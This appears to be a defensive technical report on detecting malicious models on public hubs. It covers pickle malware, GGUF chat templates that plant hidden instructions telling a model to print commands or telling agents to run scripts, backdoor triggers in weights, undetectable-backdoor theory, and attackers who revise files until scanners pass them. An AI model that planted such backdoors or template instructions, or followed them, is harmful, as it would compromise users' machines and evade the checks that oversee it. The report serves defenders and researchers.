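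The second model drew no warning and had no pickle files for a scanner to check. But by then the account, which was less than a day old, had changed its name and published a series of near-identical repositories. Its first model also contained two malicious pickle files that an ordinary scanner could detect. The account kept the same permanent ID when its name changed, so a hub that records suspicious activity under the ID would have connected that activity to the second model. The file names, which included `modeling_evil.py`, were another clue, though most attackers will choose less obvious ones.

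We can't calculate an error rate for prediction from these cases. We know about them because someone caught the attackers, and the right clues are easier to pick out afterwards. To know how well a score would have worked, we would also need to know how many harmless uploads in the same months had the same clues, and nobody has published that count.

### Honest newcomers, stolen accounts and faked clues

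A student's first model may have a thin description, no followers and a famous name in its title. A score that treats these as signs of malice will mostly flag honest beginners, as the 4,500 harmless uploads in the invented example illustrate. Blocking such uploads would be unfair and would discourage the people a public hub exists to serve. If the hub uses the score only to decide which uploads a person examines sooner, it does little harm to honest newcomers, who may never know about it.

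Checks based on account history can miss malicious uploads from stolen accounts. An attacker who takes over a well-known company's account inherits its age, followers and reputation. Jiang and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks on existing packages, and ConfuGuard treats uploads from a list of approved organisations as legitimate. Such a list reduces false alerts, but it would also clear a malicious upload from a listed organisation's stolen account.

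A hub can partly compensate by comparing an upload with the account's own past. If a company has published only Safetensors files for two years, a sudden pickle file or its first script that runs on loading deserves attention, even though both are common elsewhere. A hub could also protect likely targets in advance. PortSwigger's *Researchers outline the six key indicators* describes a study of 1.63 million npm packages that used their records to predict which ones attackers were more likely to target. A good reputation should never cancel an alert about the code.

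Attackers can also fake many of the clues. A longer description takes a minute to write, and a language model can produce hundreds. Attackers can get past checks of account age by waiting, and some do. Among 240 malicious npm packages with misleading names, Jiang and colleagues found that 32 (13.3%) received their malware at least five days after release. In the poisoned GGUF models that Düzgün found in November 2026, the main attacker likewise planted the program first and activated it later through the chat template. A hub therefore has to recalculate a repository's score whenever the repository changes.

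The script in the fake OpenAI repository avoided even that check, because it fetched its commands from an outside page that the attacker could edit without changing the repository. Only scanning the code or banning scripts that download commands would address this.

Still, some clues are harder to fake than others, which is why MeMPtec separates easy features from difficult ones. An attacker can easily invent an author's name, but needs time to age an account and many accounts to produce hundreds of likes. Those accounts can then become evidence, as they did in May. A hub also has records that outsiders can't see, such as sign-up times and network addresses. Attackers can try to disguise these, but they can't easily find out which ones the hub checks or how much weight it gives each.

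## What automated analysis misses

Scanners miss malicious models for several reasons, and better rules for judging code address only some of them. A scanner may never read the harmful part of a file, or the owner may change the file after the scan. The harm may be in the weights, which contain no code to judge. An attacker may also have revised the file until it passed every scanner.

### Data that scanners don't read

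The five malicious GGUF models that Düzgün found on 26 November 2026 came from two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid. By the next day, their download counts totaled 2,428, but nobody knows how many computers the attackers reached. One person can download a model several times, and loading any of the five did no harm by itself, so the download counts don't support the "2400+ Victims" in the title of Düzgün's report.

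The attacker Mir2k published two models with a Windows program appended after the weights. The program could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes, take screenshots and mine cryptocurrency. Runtimes ignored the program, so both models worked normally. The chat template added a hidden instruction to begin every answer with a command that would unpack and start the program if the user ran it.

The three models from timdedid were identical and contained no hidden program. When a user's message included a common phrase, their chat template inserted a false system instruction to download and run a script. This endangered only people who used the model as an agent with permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

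According to ThreatRoundup, antivirus and pickle scanners raised no alert about these files. One likely reason is their size. Hugging Face scans only files under 2 gigabytes for malware, according to its documentation, which is cited in KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). One of the Mir2k models has nine billion weights, which take up about 4.5 gigabytes even at four bits each. In the other model, the attacker had compressed the program, which removed the patterns that antivirus software recognises. The templates contained even less for scanners to detect, because their harmful part was an instruction in ordinary language.

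Reading every file in full would be slow. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the hub has 226,310 GGUF repositories, with 2.56 petabytes of weights. A machine that reads one gigabyte per second would need about 30 days to read them.

A scanner can find data appended to a GGUF file without reading any weights. The tables at the front of the file show where the weights should end, and the scanner can compare that position with the file's size. The chat template is also near the front. Düzgün's scan analysed 572,184 templates without running them.

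Düzgün credits the company Pillar Security with demonstrating hidden instructions in GGUF templates in July 2025, 16 months before these attacks. The scanners therefore missed the models mainly because nobody had set them up to check templates. They also gave no warning about the AI agent's model without weights, because they weren't set up to check the Python files that held its hostile code. The list-based scanners' false-negative rates, at most 8.4% in the October comparison, don't cover such cases because every test file was a pickle.

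### Models that change after a scan

Mir2k created 14 repositories on 22 November. Twelve were empty and named after models that people expected other developers to release, perhaps so that the attacker could fill them later. An empty repository passes any scan of its files. The attacker uploaded the two real models on 22 and 24 November with harmless templates, then replaced both templates on 26 November. Anyone who downloaded a model before that edit has the hidden program but not the instruction that leads users to start it.

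Hugging Face scans files after every change, so the edit should have led to a new scan, but the hub's scanners raised no alert about the new templates. A new scan helps only if the scanner can recognise what has changed. A check for appended data could have caught both models at upload, two to four days before the attacker activated them.

A hub could also compare each new version of a model with the previous one. The Mir2k files were large, but a reviewer could read the difference between the old and new templates in a minute. Developers often correct templates for ordinary reasons, so a change alone is weak evidence of malice. It is much stronger evidence if the new template contains an instruction for the model to print a system command.

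Even a good scanner that runs after every change has gaps:

- It can't see changes outside the repository, such as edits to the web page that supplied commands to the fake OpenAI model's script.
- It doesn't reach copies. Hugging Face had disabled all five GGUF repositories by 29 November, but on that day KIberblick found an identical copy of one file on Ollama, another site for sharing models, with 173 downloads.
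- It takes time. Software that always fetches the latest version may download a harmful edit before the scan finishes.
- It skips files that haven't changed. A model that passed in October may use a trick that researchers first describe in November, so a hub also has to rescan old files when its scanners improve.

KIberblick advises users to record the exact version and hash of a model they have checked, and to check every new version before using it. This protects them from later edits. But a matching hash shows only that a file has not changed, and the early Mir2k files already contained the malware.

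### Backdoors leave no code to find

A backdoored language model differs from a clean one only in the numbers in its weights. Both perform the same kinds of arithmetic, so the backdoored model's file contains no import, function call or command for a code scanner to detect.

Testing the model's answers rarely helps, because the tester doesn't know the trigger that activates the backdoor. Even a small language model may have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which allows 125 trillion possible three-token triggers. Trying them all would take about four years at a million tests per second. The tester would also have to recognise the harmful answer.

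Detectors therefore search for indirect signs. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarises several years of such work for the US intelligence community and distinguishes two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast and works best on small models when clean ones are available for comparison, but gets much worse on large models. Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger from a model's behaviour. It takes more computing power but was arguably the most successful method in the programme's tests, especially as the models grew.

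Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a trigger-reconstruction scanner for language models. The scanner relies on three observations:

- Backdoored models tend to reproduce fragments of the text used to train the backdoor, sometimes including the trigger.
- When the trigger is present, the model concentrates on it almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and its output often becomes unusually predictable.
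- An incomplete or slightly altered trigger often works too, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact wording.

The scanner first gets the model to produce text it has memorised. It then picks out suspicious fragments and ranks them by how strongly they produce the effects it checks for. It needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed output and flagged none of 13 clean models. The lack of false positives is encouraging, but the false-positive rate remains quite uncertain, since a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still flag none of 13 about 5% of the time. The scanner was less reliable when the harmful output varied. It reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of the six models with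 a backdoor that made them write insecure code.

Scanners that rely on memorised text may find little evidence of a backdoor triggered by a topic rather than a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a model whose backdoor responds to users who seem obsessed with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.

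### Reading the weights

Three studies from November 2026 look for backdoors in the weights themselves. In Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, the starting point is a fine-tuned model, meaning one that someone has trained further from a known base model. Khilar's method has four steps:

1. It subtracts the base model's weights from those of the suspect model, which leaves only what the extra training changed.
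2. For every token in the vocabulary, it measures how strongly these changes affect the way the early layers read that token.
3. It does the same for at least five clean models trained from the same base, and calculates how far the suspect's score for each token lies above the clean average.
4. It discards punctuation and short fragments, and returns the highest-scoring token that remains.

For one model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method picked "ledger" from 49,152 tokens. The third step is essential because any two clean models from the same base tend to score highly on the same tokens. Differences in training can also cause false alarms. An early version of the method flagged two of six clean models for this reason, but it flagged none after a correction for the overall size of the changes.

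Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, used a script to produce a one-page summary of how extra training had changed a model's weights, listing the words the changes affected most. A language model then read the summary along with a short description of what the training was supposed to do. The backdoor redirected web requests in generated code to a different host. The summary often showed the replacement host, but it couldn't reveal the trigger.

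In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested whether backdoors could be detected without a base model for comparison. They planted a backdoor in each of 114 models by editing a few neurons. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 then examined each model for up to two hours and could inspect its weights and run it. The team also built a simpler detector that measures how unusual the neurons in the last layer are.

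| Detector | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger reconstruction | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| Trigger words read from weight changes | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6, in a separate test |
| Language model reading a summary of weight changes | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 |
| Same language model reading a comparison of outputs | 46 of 47 | 1 of 160 |
| GPT-6 Astra examining the whole model | 83 of 114 | 1 of 103 |
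| Claude Opus 5.5 examining the whole model | 64 of 114 | 2 of 103 |
| Detector for unusual neurons | 32 of 35 | 3 of 31 |

The rows can't be ranked because each study used different models and backdoors. The false-alarm rate of 7 in 320, or 2.2%, is the best established because it comes from the largest group of clean models. The neuron detector's rate was 3 in 31, or 9.7%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 26%.

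Astra raised only one false alarm on the 103 clean models, but it gave no verdict on the other 102, so a hub could not use it to clear any models. Opus cleared 96 of the clean models, but it also cleared 47 of the 114 backdoored ones.

Results also depend heavily on the kind of backdoor. When Bulut planted the same redirect in LoRA adapters, small add-on files that modify a model, the language model found none of 48 from the weight summary. It found 41 when it read a comparison of the base and modified models' outputs on six example tasks. A backdoor that changed just one character of the host name went undetected from the weight summary all 12 times. Bulut could not show that the language model did better than a short script that read the same page.

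These methods are harder to use on a hub than in a laboratory. Khilar and Bulut both assume a trusted base model, and Bulut's reviewer also needs a reliable account of what the training was for. On a hub, the uploader states both the base model and the purpose of the training, and may lie about either. Zeng and colleagues' method needs neither, but it takes up to two hours per model, which is a lot when thousands arrive every day. Zeng and colleagues advise hubs to scan weights with AI agents, compare models with their declared base, and show the audit status before anyone downloads a model. They also want hubs to warn that passing an audit doesn't guarantee safety.

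Detectors can also raise false alarms over what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans. A model whose training images show cows mostly on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. This shortcut can work like a trigger, although nobody planted it. A detector that flags it has found a real defect but not a malicious model, and the weights may not show whether a trigger was planted.

Some backdoors are easier to catch when someone triggers them. *Watch the Weights* (2025) describes a monitor that checks whether a prompt activates unusual directions in the weight changes from fine-tuning. It flagged 93% to 100% of backdoor uses the first time they occurred, with a false alarm rate below 1%. Such a monitor could protect someone who has already downloaded a model, but a hub can't use it to screen uploads because it detects a backdoor only when the trigger appears in a prompt.

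### Can a backdoor be impossible to detect?

Under certain assumptions, a model can contain a backdoor that can't be found by testing the model's answers. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues, established this. One of its constructions uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The backdoored model misbehaves only if its input contains a valid signature. A tester without the key can't produce such an input, so the model's answers look the same as those of a clean one.

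This construction works for any model and requires only that some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. But the proof assumes that testers see only a model's inputs and outputs. A hub also has the weights, and might find the signature check by inspecting them.

Goldwasser and colleagues have a stronger result, which holds even when testers can see everything, including the weights. For certain simple networks trained using random numbers, an attacker can secretly choose those numbers so that no efficient test can distinguish the resulting network from an honestly trained one, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

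*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes backdoors that no test can detect, even with unlimited computing power. According to Khilar, the result covers a class of deep feedforward networks, in which data passes through the layers in one direction. Earlier theoretical work also covers some language models, but it depends on rewriting a program so that reading its code reveals no more than running it. Known methods for doing this are far too slow for practical use.

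All of these proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that attackers who can only add examples to the training data are more limited. According to Khilar's summary, poisoned data can plant a backdoor only if ordinary training can teach the model to recognise the trigger from examples, and a defender with the weights can in principle reconstruct any trigger learned this way. A signature check is too hard to learn from examples, so poisoned data can't install it.

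This distinction is of little help to model hubs, because someone who uploads a model can set every weight directly. The theory therefore rules out a scanner that is guaranteed to find every backdoor, but scanners may still find the backdoors that attackers can build today. Nobody has shown a practical undetectable backdoor in a modern language model.

### Attackers who test against the scanner

Attackers can change their files after learning what scanners detect. The strongest attack in *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, July 2026) evaded 63% of detection across ten scanners and also got past PyTorch's restricted loader.

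A detector's score can quickly go out of date, as research on ordinary malware shows. In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and Jiang (2026) trained a classifier on features of Windows programs that appeared up to September 2019, then tested it on programs from the following 12 months. Its F1 score fell from 0.975 to 0.91 within a year. Retraining every month raised the average share of malware caught from 93.6% to 95.8%, but experts had to keep labelling new samples.

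Malware developers cause some of this decline on purpose. Saul and colleagues cite evidence that developers often submit early versions to public services such as VirusTotal and revise them until no product flags them. Attackers can do the same on a model hub that displays scan results next to each file, by uploading a version from a disposable account, reading the results and trying again.

Scores measured on old samples show how well a scanner recognises known attacks. DITTO caught all 92 malicious files in its test, but nearly all of them were made before DITTO existed, so their creators could not have designed them to fool it. Scanner developers could make their scores more informative by testing only on files uploaded after they finished the scanner and by reporting results by month.

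Bulut did not test the method against an attacker who knew about it, but Khilar did. Against one kind of informed attacker, the method identified none of 16 triggers, although the evasion also broke the backdoor in some of the models. Another attacker evaded the method with a backdoor that still worked every time, and the model's ordinary answers were just as accurate.

A common reply is that evasion takes effort and leaves other evidence. Saul and colleagues make this argument about behaviour, because disguising a password-stealing program is easier than stealing passwords without reading them. Their combination of a file-feature classifier, behavioural rules and a language model's judgment kept an F1 score of 0.975 over the same year. In Khilar's test of the attacker who lost nothing, the trigger still ranked first in some individual parts of the model, though the method's overall ranking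 did not reveal it.

The GGUF attackers' evasion also had a drawback. Because they avoided running any code when the model loaded, they needed a user to copy a strange command or give an agent permission to run one. Mir2k's files still contained surplus data, and the account had created a dozen empty repositories in a day.

How far this reply holds depends on how much time and money each attempt takes. In November, the AI agent published a second malicious model five hours after its first, and a language model can revise a file hundreds of times for little money. Hubs get more lasting protection when evading detection reduces an attack's reach or reliability, as in the GGUF case, than when it only takes more work.

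### Estimating how much a hub misses

A hub can't calculate its scanner's false-negative rate from its ordinary records, because reviewers normally examine only flagged models and don't count the malicious ones that passed the scan. The hub learns of a miss when a user complains or an outside researcher reports one. If such reports increase, the scanner may have got worse, or more people may be looking for malicious models.

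A hub could estimate how many malicious models its scanner misses by having people thoroughly examine a random sample of unflagged uploads, then scaling up the result. If they examine one in every 100 unflagged uploads and find two malicious models, the best estimate is that the scanner missed about 200.

Most audits would find nothing, which is weak evidence when the sample is small. In Bulut's study, the language model flagged none of 16 models with a harmless hidden rule, but the true rate at which it flags such models could still have been as high as 21%. When a larger sample also turns up nothing, the upper limit on the rate, with 95% confidence, is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases examined.

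Suppose a hub receives 100,000 uploads in a month. Its scanner flags 1,000 of them, and reviewers confirm that 50 are malicious. The hub then audits 1,000 of the 99,000 unflagged uploads and finds no malware.

1. The upper limit is 3 in 1,000, or 0.3% of the unflagged uploads.
2. That is nearly 300 malicious models that the scanner could have missed.
3. With 50 caught and up to 300 missed, the false-negative rate could be anywhere from 0% to about 86%.

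To show that the rate is below 10%, the hub would have to rule out six or more misses. It would need to examine about 39,000 of the unflagged uploads, far more than people can inspect, and find no misses among them.

The hub can learn more from the same amount of work by sampling risky groups more heavily. Suppose that 2,000 of the unflagged uploads include code that runs on loading. If reviewers examine half of these and find nothing malicious, they can be 95% confident that the group contains no more than four malicious models. The hub still needs a smaller sample of the remaining 97,000, because they may contain an attack it hasn't thought of. To estimate the total across both groups, the hub has to weight each malicious model it finds by how heavily it sampled that group. If it examines half of the first group and one in 100 of the second, each malicious model found counts as two in the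 first group and 100 in the second.

An audit has to use better methods than the scanner it is checking, because rerunning the same tools will repeat the same mistakes. Reviewers need to read the templates and Python files, check for surplus data and load the model in a sandbox. Even then, they may not recognise a backdoor, so the audit could estimate how many attacks in code, templates and hidden data the scanner misses, but not how many backdoored models are on the hub.

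A scan like Düzgün's could supplement random audits and would take less work than they do. It checked every public model repository for a few specific tricks, so its result doesn't have to be extrapolated from a sample. A hub could run a similar search whenever researchers describe a new technique, and record how many of the models it finds had already passed the regular scan. That total would be a minimum for the number of models the regular scan missed, since the search finds only the tricks it targets.

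## Why most alerts are false when malware is rare

A scanner that wrongly flags fewer than one harmless model in a hundred can still be wrong about nearly everything it flags. The argument runs as follows:

1. Malicious uploads are rare. The figures that Zhao and colleagues published in 2024 work out at about one in 4,800 pickle-type files.
2. Every scanner flags some harmless files.
3. Harmless files are so numerous that even a small share of them outnumbers all the malicious ones. Most flagged files are therefore harmless.

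Most alerts are false only if the scanner's false-positive rate is higher than the base rate, the share of all uploads that are malicious. If one upload in 4,800 is malicious, a scanner that wrongly flags only one harmless upload in 10,000 would be right about most of its alerts, even though malware is rare. The argument therefore depends on measurements of both rates, which are less certain than the published percentages suggest.

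### The formula for precision

Precision, the share of flagged files that are malicious, depends on three numbers: the base rate *b*, the false-positive rate *f*, and the detection rate *d*, which is the share of malicious files that the scanner flags. Of all uploads, a share *b* × *d* is malicious and flagged, while a share (1 − *b*) × *f* is harmless and flagged. This gives:

precision = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

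The formula is a case of Bayes' theorem, and people tend to leave out *b* when they estimate the answer in their heads. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) gives the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of having it.

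Axelsson applied the same reasoning to software that searches a computer system's activity logs for break-ins, using a hypothetical small office whose machines produce a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, give a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% are real. Axelsson calls the probabilities subjective, but across a wide range of them, such a detector is limited more by its false-positive rate than by the share of intrusions it recognises.

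When malware is much rarer than false alerts, precision is close to *b* × *d* / *f*, where *b* is the share of models that are malicious, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-positive rate. The detection rate can't exceed 100%, so raising it from ModelScan's 92% improves precision by less than a tenth. Lowering the false-positive rate can improve precision far more. In the October 2026 comparison by Qin and colleagues, false-positive rates ranged from 99.5% for Fickling to 0.7% for DITTO.

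### A worked example for a hub

Zhao and colleagues identified 76 malicious models among 362,589 in pickle formats (335,893 PyTorch and 26,696 other), or about 21 per 100,000. Suppose a hub receives 100,000 new pickle files with the same share of malware and scans them with DITTO, which performs as it did in its test.

1. The batch contains 21 malicious files and 99,979 harmless ones.
2. DITTO flags all 21 malicious files.
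3. It also flags 0.7% of the harmless files, or about 700.
4. Of the 721 flagged files, 21 are malicious, so precision is 2.9%.

DITTO's precision on the test set was 93%. Both calculations use the same error rates, but 92 of the 1,051 test models (9%) were malicious, more than 400 times the share in this batch.

The table repeats the calculation for other error rates, including two that none of these scanners reached in the test.

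| Scanner | False-positive rate | Malicious files flagged | Harmless files flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 28.7% | 21 | 28,694 | 0.07% |
| ModelScan | 4.9% | 19 | 4,899 | 0.4% |
| DITTO | 0.7% | 21 | 700 | 2.9% |
| Hypothetical | 0.1% | 21 | 100 | 17% |
| Hypothetical | 0.02% | 21 | 20 | 51% |

For half of the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate has to fall to about 0.02%, one thirty-fifth of DITTO's.

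Even with a precision of 2.9%, DITTO is a large improvement on having no scanner. A reviewer who opened files at random would look at about 4,800 for each malicious one, compared with 34 among DITTO's alerts. Fickling's default list flags nearly everything, so reviewing its alerts would be no better than opening files at random.

Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of a scanner when malware is this rare, because a program that marked every file safe would be right 99.98% of the time.

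The rarity of malware also changes how to read complaints about false alerts. JFrog judged that more than 96% of the hub's "unsafe" labels from pickle scanning were wrong, but a scan that rarely flags harmless files could produce that result. Suppose the scan caught all 21 malicious files in the batch above and these made up 4% of its alerts. It would then have flagged 504 harmless files, a false-positive rate of only 0.5%.

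### How rare are malicious models?

The rate of 21 per 100,000 is uncertain. MalHug missed an unknown number of malicious models, and some of the 76 it found were demonstrations. Zhao and colleagues scanned a copy of a collection that had built up over years. Hugging Face had already removed some malicious models from that collection, so the share among new uploads may well be higher.

Two recent studies help to check how rare malicious models are, both using scanners that load a model and monitor what it does. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes ModelShield, which gives each model a sample input where needed and records the model's requests to the operating system. Ali and Case scanned 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026 and confirmed 41 as malicious. By 19 August they had scanned another 224,164 and found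 105 more. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) describes RE-MOAT, which found 23 malicious files among 77,974 from repositories last updated in 2025.

The table compares these counts with those from earlier scans.

| Scan | Malicious | Examined | Per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelTracer, mostly popular models, 2024 | 14 | 12,793 | 109 |
| MalHug, pickle-type models, 2024 | 76 | 362,589 | 21 |
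| RE-MOAT, PyTorch and Keras files, 2025 | 23 | 77,974 | 29 |
| ModelShield, new models, March to May 2026 | 41 | 105,000 | 39 |
| ModelShield, new models, to August 2026 | 105 | 224,164 | 47 |
| ModelShield, real-world malware only, both periods | 4 | 329,164 | 1.2 |
| Search of GGUF repositories, November 2026 | 5 | 226,310 | 2.2 |

The GGUF figure combines the five malicious models Düzgün found with the number of GGUF repositories Faisal reported. It is about a tenth of the MalHug figure, but the two scans differed too much to show that malware became rarer or that GGUF is ten times safer. They looked for different attacks, since a GGUF file can't contain the kind of code that MalHug searches for. All five GGUF models were built to attack users rather than to demonstrate an attack. The GGUF search also covered only models that were online on one day, so it missed any that had already been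 removed.

The base rate depends more on what counts as malicious than on the year or the format. Ali and Case classify only four of their 146 finds as real-world malware. One was a fake Qwen2 model whose weights file was 10 kilobytes instead of the expected 300 megabytes and gave an outside server control of the computer. If only uploads like these count, the base rate is about 1 per 100,000, and DITTO's precision in the worked example drops to 0.2%, or one real attack in nearly 600 alerts.

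The base rate also differs between hubs. ModelShield found no malicious models among 30,000 from ModelScope, but would have found about 12 at Hugging Face's rate over the same weeks. A scanner's precision on one hub is therefore a poor guide to its precision on another.

With a false-positive rate of 0.7%, most alerts are still false at every base rate in the table, with precision between 0.2% and 13%. For half of the alerts to be real, about 700 in every 100,000 uploads would have to be malicious, more than six times the highest rate in the table.

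### What a perfect test score can show

With Gemini as its language model, DITTO flagged none of the 959 harmless test models, but its false-positive rate could still be above zero. By the rule used earlier for audits, the upper limit with 95% confidence is 3 divided by 959, or about 0.3%. At that rate, the hub in the worked example would get about 310 false alerts and 21 real ones, so about 94% of its alerts would be false.

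The estimate for default DITTO is similarly uncertain because it is based on only seven false alerts. Its true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 1.5%, which puts its precision between 1% and 7%.

For half of its alerts to be real, a scanner can wrongly flag no more than 0.02% of harmless models. Showing that it meets this limit would take a test on about 14,000 harmless models with no false alarms, or about 23,000 with one. Someone also has to confirm that the models are harmless, and Qin and colleagues inspected 706 by hand.

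The scanner missed none of the 92 malicious test files, but its false-negative rate could still be as high as about 3%. In the worked example, that is less than one missed file in 100,000, so it hardly affects precision, though it matters more to the person who downloads the missed file. Both limits assume that the test files are a random sample of the files the scanner will check, which the malicious ones were not.

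### Awkward files in the test set

The harmless files were not a random sample either. The 21 files that the hub had labelled "unsafe" made up 0.2% of the pickle files in Qin and colleagues' survey but 2.2% of the harmless models in the test.

In the best case, ModelScan would flag only those 21 in the whole survey, giving it a false-positive rate of 0.22% instead of 4.9%. Its precision at the MalHug base rate would then be about 8%, which is 20 times the figure in the table, but about 92% of its alerts would still be false.

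It is harder to tell which way the selection affects DITTO, because most of its false alerts came from missing details in the record, and such gaps could be more or less common among obscure uploads than among the popular models in the test.

A scanner's false-positive rate also depends on what the tester counts as an alert. Qin and colleagues' totals imply that PickleScan flagged 95 of the 252 harmless models it could scan in Kellas and colleagues' collection. Ali and Case ran it on the same collection and counted 16, probably because they ignored its warnings about unknown names. This stricter definition of an alert also made PickleScan miss five of the 84 files labelled malicious, including the mislabelled sentiment model. Fickling's results differ even more between the two tests. It caught all but one of the attacks it could scan in the October comparison, but only two of 84 in Ali and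 Case's test, where it could not read PyTorch's archives.

Axelsson also raises the related problem of choosing a unit of analysis. DITTO's 0.7% false-alert rate applies to files, but a reviewer may prefer to work through repositories. The survey found about ten pickle files in each repository that had any. If errors on separate files were independent, nearly 7% of harmless repositories with ten pickle files would contain at least one false alert. Files in one repository usually come from the same code, so their errors will cluster, and the real figure should lie between 0.7% and 7%.

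### Alerts on real uploads

A field test avoids some of these problems because it uses models as they arrive. Ali and Case ran four free static scanners (ModelScan, PickleScan, Fickling and ModelAudit) on 10,000 of the models they had collected. Together the scanners flagged 565. Manual inspection confirmed eight as malicious, so 98.6% of the alerts were false, even though the combined false-positive rate was only 5.6%.

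Some of the hub's milder labels are probably no better. JFrog reported in March 2025 that scanners had marked more than 28,000 models on Hugging Face as "suspicious", including a legitimate one with three million downloads a month. The company blamed rules that flag every Keras Lambda layer, and warned that users would learn to ignore the label.

Software registries had the same problem earlier. PyPI introduced malware checks in 2020. *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches* (2022) found that the checks produced an overwhelming number of false positives, although the maintainers interviewed still considered the experiment valuable. According to *One Detector Fits All* (2025), PyPI dropped the project after two years because of the false alerts.

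*One Detector Fits All* also shows that better results are possible. Over 37 days of PyPI uploads, its detector found an average of 2.48 malicious packages and raised 2.18 false alarms a day, a precision of 53%. Malicious uploads may be more common on PyPI than on a model hub, which could partly explain the better results. Operators can choose how much evidence an alert requires, and requiring more usually reduces false alarms but misses more attacks.

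### A scanner with no false alerts

RE-MOAT is the strongest evidence against the premise that every scanner flags some harmless models. It flagged 23 of 77,974 files, and manual inspection confirmed that all 23 were malicious. Because it flagged none of the almost 78,000 harmless files, the upper limit on its false-positive rate is about 0.004%, well below the 0.02% that the worked example requires. If the rate were at that limit and malware were as common as RE-MOAT found, nearly nine in ten alerts would be real.

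RE-MOAT does this by comparing what a model does with what its framework normally does. The developers recorded actions, such as opening certain files or starting a thread, by 600 harmless models they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face. They checked each kind of action by hand and listed the expected ones for each framework and each stage of a model's use. Any action not on the list counts as a violation. Importing `getattr` doesn't affect the verdict unless the model then does something unusual.

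However, the developers left out 10,815 of the 88,789 files they collected, or 12%, because these needed software that was not installed. Models with unusual requirements are the most likely to behave unusually, so these files might have caused false alerts. A hub can't leave them out, since an attacker could then avoid the scan by adding a requirement. If it sent them all to reviewers instead, the reviewers would have 10,838 files to check. Unless the excluded files also contained malware, only 23 of those would be malicious, and the share of real attacks would be back to 0.2%.

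The field test also covered only loading, so an attack that runs at the model's first prediction would have gone undetected. The test can't show how many attacks RE-MOAT missed, because people inspected only the files it flagged.

ModelShield shows that detectors that watch behaviour can miss attacks. It raised no false alerts on 252 harmless models, a sample too small to rule out a false-alert rate of 1.2%, but it failed to flag 37 of the 84 files labelled malicious. In 23 of those 37, the code ran without doing anything harmful, typically just printing a message. Nine attacks needed Windows or software that was missing, four were broken or incomplete, and the last file was the mislabelled sentiment model. A hub that doesn't want alerts about harmless demonstrations could accept most of these misses, but not the attacks on Windows users.

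### Requiring two scanners to agree

Acting only when two scanners flag the same file can, in theory, greatly reduce false alerts. If DITTO wrongly flags 0.7% of harmless files, ModelScan wrongly flags 4.9%, and their errors are independent, both will flag only 0.034% of those files. The hub in the worked example would get about 34 false alerts and 19 real ones, raising precision from 2.9% to 36%.

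The result depends on the scanners making independent errors, meaning that a harmless file flagged by one is no more likely than any other harmless file to be flagged by the other. Scanners that use similar lists are far from independent. In Ali and Case's test, ModelScan and PickleScan wrongly flagged the same 16 of the 252 harmless models. If their errors had been independent, they would have had only about one in common.

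Requiring these two scanners to agree would therefore have removed no false alerts. It would also have missed some attacks, because a malicious file gets through if either scanner misses it. PickleScan caught 79 malicious files and ModelScan caught 75, so they could have agreed on at most 75. In the October comparison, ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling all flagged the same 21 harmless files too. So three alerts about a YOLO model that imports `getattr` are one piece of evidence, like the new account and the first upload in the earlier example.

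Agreement between scanners is stronger evidence when they examine different things. DITTO cleared YOLO models that the name-matching scanners had flagged, so its errors may overlap less with theirs. A hub would have to measure that overlap on its own harmless uploads before relying on the 36% figure. It would also need a rule for files that only one scanner can read, because ModelScan failed to finish scanning a fifth of the files in the October comparison.

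Clues from outside the file are even more promising, because the reasons for a false alert about code have little to do with who uploaded it. With the invented likelihood ratio of 10 for a description copied from a famous model, an alert about a file with such a description would have a 23% chance of being real, compared with 2.9% for DITTO's alerts overall. This assumes that copied descriptions are no more common among DITTO's false alerts than among other harmless uploads.

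## Running the human review queue

In the worked example, only 2.9% of DITTO's alerts were real, so deleting every flagged model would remove about 33 harmless ones for each malicious one. A hub can instead use the flags only to decide what a person examines first. An alert list that is 2.9% correct is good enough for that, because reviewing it is far better than opening files at random. A wrong flag then takes a few minutes of the reviewer's time, and the publisher may never know about it.

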